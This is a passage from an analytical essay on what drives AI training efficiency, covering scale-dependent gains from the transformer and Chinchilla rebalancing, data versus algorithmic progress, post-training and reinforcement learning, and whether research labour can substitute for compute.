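The other innovation that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend on scale is a change in how developers divide training compute between network size and text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of tokens of text, so on a fixed compute budget a larger network must be trained on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a network about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who called their model Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same tenfold increase.

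Later researchers traced the earlier recommendation to a few technical choices that distorted the fitted exponents. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of the parameter count, and given every run the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises from near zero.

To estimate how much compute the mistake wasted, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is true and that developers followed Kaplan's formula. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use for the frontier of 2023, Kaplan's formula gives a network of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The best allocation under their version of the Chinchilla law is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Kaplan model's limited size would add about 0.09 to its loss, and its limited training text would add 0.43.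 With the better allocation, each adds around 0.2, and a developer could match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

The saving grows with scale because the two recommendations differ more at larger budgets. The same formula gives a gain of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but about 18 at 10^24. This helps explain why the correction took two years. Byrnes points out that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

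Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many developers' training recipes are unknown. A company that was already training smaller networks on more text would have gained less from the correction. Rebalancing is also an unusual kind of idea, because it recovered efficiency that developers had been losing to an earlier error.

### Adding up the gains

The experiments and the values from other studies account for a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

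| Source | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's formula | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88%. Their combined value of about 1,300 is more certain than how much each contributed. The scaling runs compared LSTMs with early-style transformers, using a sensible balance of model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues then calculated how much of the transformer's advantage a developer would have lost by following Kaplan, and attributed that part to rebalancing.

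The total is about 2.1 times a year, compared with the 2.8 times a year implied by Ho and colleagues' figure. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, errors in the slopes, or many small ideas that nobody tested. Even if small ideas accounted for all of it, the transformer and the rebalancing would still supply about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. However, the extrapolation itself could be badly wrong.

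A developer with very little compute would have seen much slower progress. At 10^16 FLOP, software may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, while Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times as efficient.

Published totals vary. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 gives 6,930 times for the same period, about double the current figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes more than 20,000 times from an earlier version, extended to about 10^23 FLOP. Forethought uses 21,400 times for the years up to 2025, compared with 155 times if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. On those figures, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute but would have doubled every 13 months without it, and most of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer. The totals have changed a lot between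 versions, but the share that depends on scale has stayed near 90%.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The main weakness is that the conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so estimating how LSTMs would perform at 2023 budgets means extending a line over five orders of magnitude, where a small error in the slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the total in every case.

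The very narrow error bars on the fitted exponents measure only how well a straight line fits the small runs on a log plot. If LSTMs improve faster or slower than the line predicts beyond 10^17 FLOP, the data would not show it.

The transformer's measured advantage also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM because it beat a two-layer version at every size they tested and improved faster with compute. They also removed dropout, a common safeguard against memorising the training data, because the LSTM did better without it. These choices are fair for small models, but the transformers became both wider and deeper as they grew, while the LSTM only became wider. Someone building a huge LSTM would probably look for a better way to enlarge it, and the transformer's advantage over that network could be smaller.

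The training signal in the LSTMs travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have put them at a disadvantage by limiting what they learned about longer passages. But all the models worked with passages of just 128 tokens, so the comparison largely missed the transformer's strength with long texts. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

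Other evidence makes a difference in slope more plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech, which also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. But Hestness and colleagues, working before transformers became common, found that changing the architecture mostly did not affect the slope. The switch to the transformer may therefore have been unusual, and forecasters should hesitate to assume that the next new architecture will also change the slope.

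The experiments measure the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss on one dataset. They leave out better data, post-training, and changes that save time or memory without reducing the number of operations. They also understate the benefit of ideas that make training more reliable, such as better normalisation.

### Mixture of experts as a third large idea

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two later papers as evidence that the gain grows with compute. The gain was 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These figures are inconsistent about the size of the effect, because a gain that grows with compute should be larger at the larger budget.

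If 7 is the better figure for 2023, the reconstructed total rises from 3,360 to about 11,800. About 97% of that total, on a log scale, would then come from innovations whose gains grow with compute, which strengthens the case that gains depend on scale. But the transformer's own share would fall from 72% to 63%, so there would be less reason to think the gains came from one idea.

The number of large ideas also depends partly on how an idea is defined. The early-style transformer in these experiments used the AdamW optimiser and initialised its weights as GPT-2 and BERT did, though both models came after the original transformer. Any benefit from these refinements counts towards the transformer's gain in the table. Listing them separately would give more ideas with smaller gains.

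### Progress since the transformer

The switch to the transformer may account for most of the gains of the 2010s. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, up to 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer techniques that they did not test.

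His estimate in the first version of the essay was only 3 to 5 times, and he raised it after readers listed techniques he had missed. One commenter named more than a dozen that DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot had used, including an optimiser called Muon that may account for a factor of 2 by itself. Someone involved in the Gundlach study replied that the study covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023, and that several of the later ones on the commenter's list were probably important. Companies also keep some methods secret, so an outsider's list is probably incomplete.

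Byrnes puts four other kinds of improvement in separate categories. The first is better data, although he does not know how much it has added to training efficiency. The second is techniques for handling long texts, which are probably very important, but he could not express their value as a single factor. The third is new forms of post-training and the ability to process images, which changed what models can do and are hard to describe as efficiency. The fourth is optimisation for particular hardware, which can help a lot but always has a ceiling. For example, a chip cannot do more than 100% of the calculations it is capable of.

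Byrnes therefore finds Amodei's account hard to believe. Three tenfold multipliers since 2018 would already give a 1,000-fold gain, and Byrnes thinks that with the small and medium multipliers included, Amodei must mean at least a 3,000-fold gain in seven years. Some readers replied that Amodei was guessing at the current rate and did not claim it had always been that high, in which case the total would be lower.

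Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but because they are hard to connect, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. This makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but an outsider who records the growth in compute has already counted that gain. Published figures collected by a commenter support this. They put the share of capacity in use at 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 chips for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39% on about 32,000 chips for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Years of work on efficiency mostly kept pace with the growing number of chips.

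Amodei and Byrnes may also be measuring different things. Amodei defines a multiplier by the cost of reaching a score on a task such as coding, so his figures can include cheaper arithmetic and perhaps better data. Byrnes, in his tenfold estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues consider only the learning algorithm. A company could therefore find many multipliers in Amodei's sense while its learning algorithm improved slowly.

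### Checking the estimate with nanochat

Byrnes tested his account against nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight modern chips, which cost $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction.

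Both models are transformers of modest size, so the switch from LSTMs plays no part in the comparison. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction could consist of

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

with 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for better data. On this division, the learning algorithm improved by about 26% a year, which is consistent with his broader estimate.

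However, he chose the factors to make their product match the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible. A 20-fold improvement in algorithms and a twofold improvement in data would match the total equally well. Training nanochat on GPT-2's original text, or GPT-2 on nanochat's, would help to separate the effects of algorithms and data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the whole reduction to algorithms. If part of it came from faster chips, the paper overstates software progress in the way Byrnes warns about.

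Small ideas can still add up when many people pursue the same target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, participants compete to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and they have set a long series of records. A rough statistical analysis posted in reply to Byrnes found that early changes, such as the Muon optimiser, brought larger improvements per record than later ones. One would expect this if participants find the best ideas first, although the slowdown was moderate.

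Byrnes cares about these numbers because they bear on an older debate about machine learning. One view is that once people seriously try to do something with a given amount of data and hardware, they quickly get close to the best efficiency possible without a completely different approach. The other is that a great many improvements remain, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to discover. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the first view better, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. The speedrun and the longer list of recent techniques give some support to the second.

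### Whether researchers find the ideas they are looking for

Even if most past gains depended on growing compute, future ones might not have to. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which capability is simply algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, does not fit the evidence. They illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative, in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and C is capability:

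$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling the quality of the algorithms does not increase capability, because there is too little compute to take advantage of them. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. If progress works this way, better algorithms would soon stop helping a developer whose compute had stopped growing.

But they also offer another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have discovered methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to grow and looked for methods that would use it well. A company with little compute has no reason to search for an architecture that helps only in very large training runs, and it could not confirm that one worked if it found it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might search for ways to get more from small runs, as some academic labs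 already do.

The choice of methods in the Gundlach study gives this explanation some support. The study tested components that developers still use in modern transformers. A technique that helped only small models would have disappeared from leading systems as they grew, so the study would not have included it. The study could therefore understate how much people have found, or could have found, at small scale.

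University research provides evidence on the other side. Most university researchers have worked with small budgets throughout this period and had good reason to publish any method that made small models much better. If large gains of that kind were easy to find, some would probably have become standard, at least among people who train small models. But many academics may have been aiming for methods that would scale, since those attract the most attention, so their record is an imperfect test.

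Forecasts are also uncertain because, Forethought suggests, each level of compute may make a new set of ideas worthwhile. If so, the number and size of the ideas available at past levels may be of little help in predicting those at future levels. Software could improve more slowly than before if compute stood still, or its progress could speed up if today's much larger computers have brought unexplored ideas within reach.

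## How much comes from better data and post-training

The estimates so far give little information about the contribution of training data. Developers changed their data a great deal over the same years, so some of the progress credited to algorithms may be due to data. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, which seems to have produced much of the progress after 2023.

### How better data saves compute

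Training on a page of spam takes as much compute as training on a page of a textbook, but it teaches a model much less that is useful. Developers can therefore save compute by filtering out the worst text and adjusting the mix, for example by raising the share of code or mathematics. They can also add new text, either by paying experts to write problems and explain the solutions or by using text written by a model, called synthetic data.

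In distillation, developers usually filter the teacher model's outputs before training the student on them. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes several ways to do so, such as keeping only solutions with the right final answer, or only problems that the student gets wrong. Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. This is a 33-fold gain only if one leaves out the compute used for BERT. Distillation saves much more compute when people run a model than when they train it. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year.

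The teacher's text costs little compared with developing a leading model. In *What I learned this week*, a set of rough notes, Patel supposes that copying a frontier model takes a trillion tokens of its output, though he says he has no idea whether that is correct. At $25 per million tokens, the price he gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the text would cost $25 million. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay on Patel's website, uses the ease of distillation to argue that data is the real driver of progress. Its reasons are that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that a rival can obtain data through a public interface but not training tricks. However, a student can copy an ability whether the teacher got it from data, a better algorithm or more compute, so fast copying shows that data can transfer abilities between models but not how the first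 model got them.

### Millidge's argument

The best-known argument for the importance of data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters often divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute does not explain. Millidge argues that they should count data separately because it makes up a large fraction of that remainder.

Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what people test. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions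 about old forum posts and the history of spam, but nobody tests for those. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next.

He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

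Millidge admits he is arguing from experience and presents no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate data quality, since Qwen3 also trained on more text, which takes more compute. His argument also explains some measurements better than others. Synthetic mathematics can greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics test, but it should do little for the model's loss on Wikipedia, the kind of measure behind the 22,000-fold software gain. Epoch AI has a similar doubt, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Even so, it thinks better data is the more likely explanation for the recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute.

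As a direct test, Millidge proposed training models with the methods of 2022 and of 2025, on the data of 2022 and of 2025, using the same compute. He said he would bet heavily that the data would make the bigger difference.

### Crossing model recipes with text collections

Patel and his collaborators published a fuller version of this test in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The collections run from OpenWebText, made of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

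They trained models from scratch with different combinations of recipes and collections, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss on any one dataset would have been a poor way to compare the models because their training text varied.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
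|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 (compounded from the yearly rate) |

The six-year gains for data and models are those at 10^19 FLOP. On a log scale, they give data about 65% of the credit.

The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Across all 49 combinations of text and recipe, the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe usually worked without new text, and new text without a new recipe. But the gains in compute did not fully multiply. The newest text alone gave a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe alone 3.7, which multiply to 44, but changing both gave only about 15. The newest recipe would therefore add a factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already had the newest text, and the newest text would add about 4 for one who already had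 the newest recipe. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, raises data's share to about 72%.

The experiment is far from the frontier, with a largest budget about two million times smaller than GPT-4's. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel's group suspects that this material helps little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose, and a programming test might well reverse the ranking. The group also did only limited tuning of the training settings, so the figure for model recipes is less certain than its error bars indicate.

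They warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered. They think it helped mainly by making large training runs possible, because it kept them stable and reduced the memory and time they needed. A small run that would have worked anyway doesn't show the benefit of a change that prevents a huge run from failing. The experiment also leaves out synthetic and expert-written data, which are much of what Millidge had in mind. Most of the collections it covers are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selecting from the same archive can help.

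### Filtering matters less as compute grows

Patel's group also suspects that careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The loosest removed pages with hardly any common English words and kept about half of the text. The strictest also removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text.

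The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. The strictest filter left 14 million tokens, so a model soon had little new to learn from them. Junk text also did surprisingly little harm to large models. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved the 330-million-parameter model, probably because a scrambled document still shows which words occur together.

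Unfiltered text needs more compute to overtake filtered text when the collection is larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate such results to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a collection 24,000 times larger than any they used. They estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs.

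Filtering is therefore likely to remain useful for years. *TBDFiltering* (2026) found that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. But the gain from filtering seems to shrink as compute grows, which is unusual for a scale-dependent innovation. The transformer's gain over older networks, by contrast, grows with compute. If filtering does help less at larger scales, the 12-fold gain from data in Patel's experiment may be too high for frontier models. This pattern for filtering does not carry over to expert-written or synthetic data, which add useful text instead of removing bad text.

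### How much post-training added

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of its models before post-training. These figures help to separate the contribution of pre-training from that of post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times faster.

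Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains.

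OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the figures could miss improvements in other areas. It also changed how its models split text into tokens, which might distort the comparison. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The figures also don't show how much compute each model took. If a later model reached GPT-4's loss with less compute, its pre-training had improved too. Still, models improved so much in this period that post-training probably accounts for most of the gain. Pre-training has since become important again. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

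*ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark that compares models before and after post-training. The pre-trained models scored 7.5% on average, and their developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Some of this difference may come from learning to follow instructions and answer in the right format, which makes existing knowledge usable but does not add to it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

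Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced the reasoning models, and it is hard to classify as purely an improvement in data or in algorithms. In a typical method, the model attempts the same problem 16 times and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. The training signal for an attempt is its score minus the average score on that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

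*The sample efficiency black hole* describes this as a way to make synthetic data, in which developers use compute to find good solutions and then train the model on them. Developers also buy worked examples from experts, partly so that the model succeeds often enough to learn this way.

It is hard to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. Calculating the compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much pre-training an ordinary model needs to perform as well, and possibly no amount would be enough. Loss can't be used to measure the gain either, because OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce it. Forethought adds that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on all the earlier choices of data and training, which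 a clean experiment would have to control for.

### Raising the ceiling or learning faster

Even two versions of reinforcement learning can be hard to compare in this way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare them, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the share of new problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

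$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the share solved after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for the compute needed to reach a score R gives

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

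If one recipe has half the C_mid of another and everything else is equal, it needs half the compute to reach any given score, so its gain is 2. If the ceilings differ, the gain depends on the score. Suppose two recipes have ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61, the same C_mid, and a B of 2. The recipe with the lower ceiling needs 1.3 times as much compute as the other to solve 40% of the problems and 2.3 times as much to solve 50%, and it can never solve 55%.

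The table shows the main effects that Khatri and colleagues found.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Up from 0.52 to 0.61 | No consistent gain |
| Newer formula for turning scores into weight changes | Much higher | Slightly faster |
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's best with a sixth of the compute |
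| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| Longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Updating the model while it is still generating attempts | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of rescaling the training signal | About the same | About the same |

Researchers who rely on short tests can therefore pick the wrong recipe, since small batches and short reasoning look better at first but end up worse. But they do not always need a full-length run to avoid this mistake. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, and closely predicted the second half.

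The effects also depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and when they reverted them one at a time, most of the differences in ceiling nearly disappeared. Without the newer formula, for example, the model reached a similar ceiling but learned more slowly. The more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. As with the transformer's components, a change can look much more valuable on an old baseline than in a modern system.

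### Ideas, experiments or money?

Much of this work needs few deep ideas. A researcher can choose between two text collections without a theory of what makes text good, by training a small model on each and comparing the models. *DataDecide* (2025) examines how much compute such tests need to correctly rank collections for a model with 1 billion parameters. ScaleRL combines methods that other researchers had already published, and Khatri and colleagues contributed by finding out which ones work together at scale. Their study used newer chips than the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and more than four times as many chip-hours. If most software progress is of this kind, that supports the view that progress depends mainly on experiments.

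However, some data work depends on an important idea. One example is using automatically checked answers as training data, which nobody would have thought of by comparing web filters. Synthetic data in general is also hard to classify, because generating it takes a good method. Counting all of it as data would understate how much ideas contributed.

Expert-written examples depend more on money than on ideas or experiments. Millidge compared them to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. He thought that a system needing so many examples must lack some core ability to learn, and that covering every human skill with examples would be slow and extremely expensive. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that models trained with reinforcement learning already generalise to some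 extent. The more they generalise, the fewer skills developers will have to buy examples for.

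## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Comparing two text collections or two reinforcement learning recipes requires chips but little theory. If most software progress comes from such comparisons, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would gain little from more or better researchers. But good researchers may get more out of the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping unpromising ones early. To the extent that they can do this, better ideas could make up for a shortage of research compute.

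### What developers use their compute for

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion to inference, or running finished models for users. The final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost only about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion of R&D compute paid for work such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research.

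These figures are approximate. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Press reports put the research part at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. It also had to guess the cost of GPT-4.5's final run, which it thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market.

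| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, for example while someone fixes a bug. The estimates are too rough to show whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's do not. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is a guess about one model, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million.

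More recent figures show OpenAI devoting a larger share of its compute to users and Anthropic a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Its computing capacity about quadrupled that year, so its R&D compute probably still almost tripled. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. That is half of the $34 billion in total spending that Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports.

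Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its share sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that at most 27% of this went to serving customers, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. It estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose the split among these three uses.

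The companies for which both figures are available also spend more on compute than on staff. In the 2025 accounts compiled by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much, even though the staff costs include people who do no research. Companies value experiments at current prices, but their budgets alone don't show how well their researchers would cope with fewer.

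### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research using a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

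K is research compute, L is research labour and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits what the other can do. At exactly 1, the formula becomes

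$$F = K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so research effort is

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

If labour keeps growing, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and effort approaches 2 but never passes it. The table gives the results for larger increases in labour and for higher elasticities.

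| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | 1.998 | 30 | 240 |

The elasticity changes the answer by a factor of just over two for a tenfold increase, but by a factor of 120 for a 900-fold increase. It therefore matters little to a developer deciding whether to hire a few more researchers, and much more to someone forecasting what would happen if AI systems did the research.

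Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. For a company that minimises its costs, each weight equals that input's share of spending at the starting point. The budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest a weight of around three-quarters for compute. A tenfold increase in labour would then raise effort only 1.3-fold, 1.8-fold or 2.4-fold at the three elasticities.

Research effort is not the same as progress, either. Whitfill and Wu connect the two with

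$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it rises and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, a 3.2-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only 1.8-fold. The exponent φ describes whether proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better (above 1) or harder (below 1). If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling, so the growth rate can keep rising only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off explosive growth.

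### An estimate from four companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that minimises costs chooses its inputs so that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. At an elasticity of 2, the company would use 100 times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill would grow tenfold relative to its wage bill. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill would shrink by about two-thirds relative to wages.

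The data cover 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With raw research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

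Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test using a thousandth of the largest training run's compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

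The two versions give different results because the prices of their inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment close to the size of the largest run became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if their researchers could not work without them.

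Neither estimate deserves much weight. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

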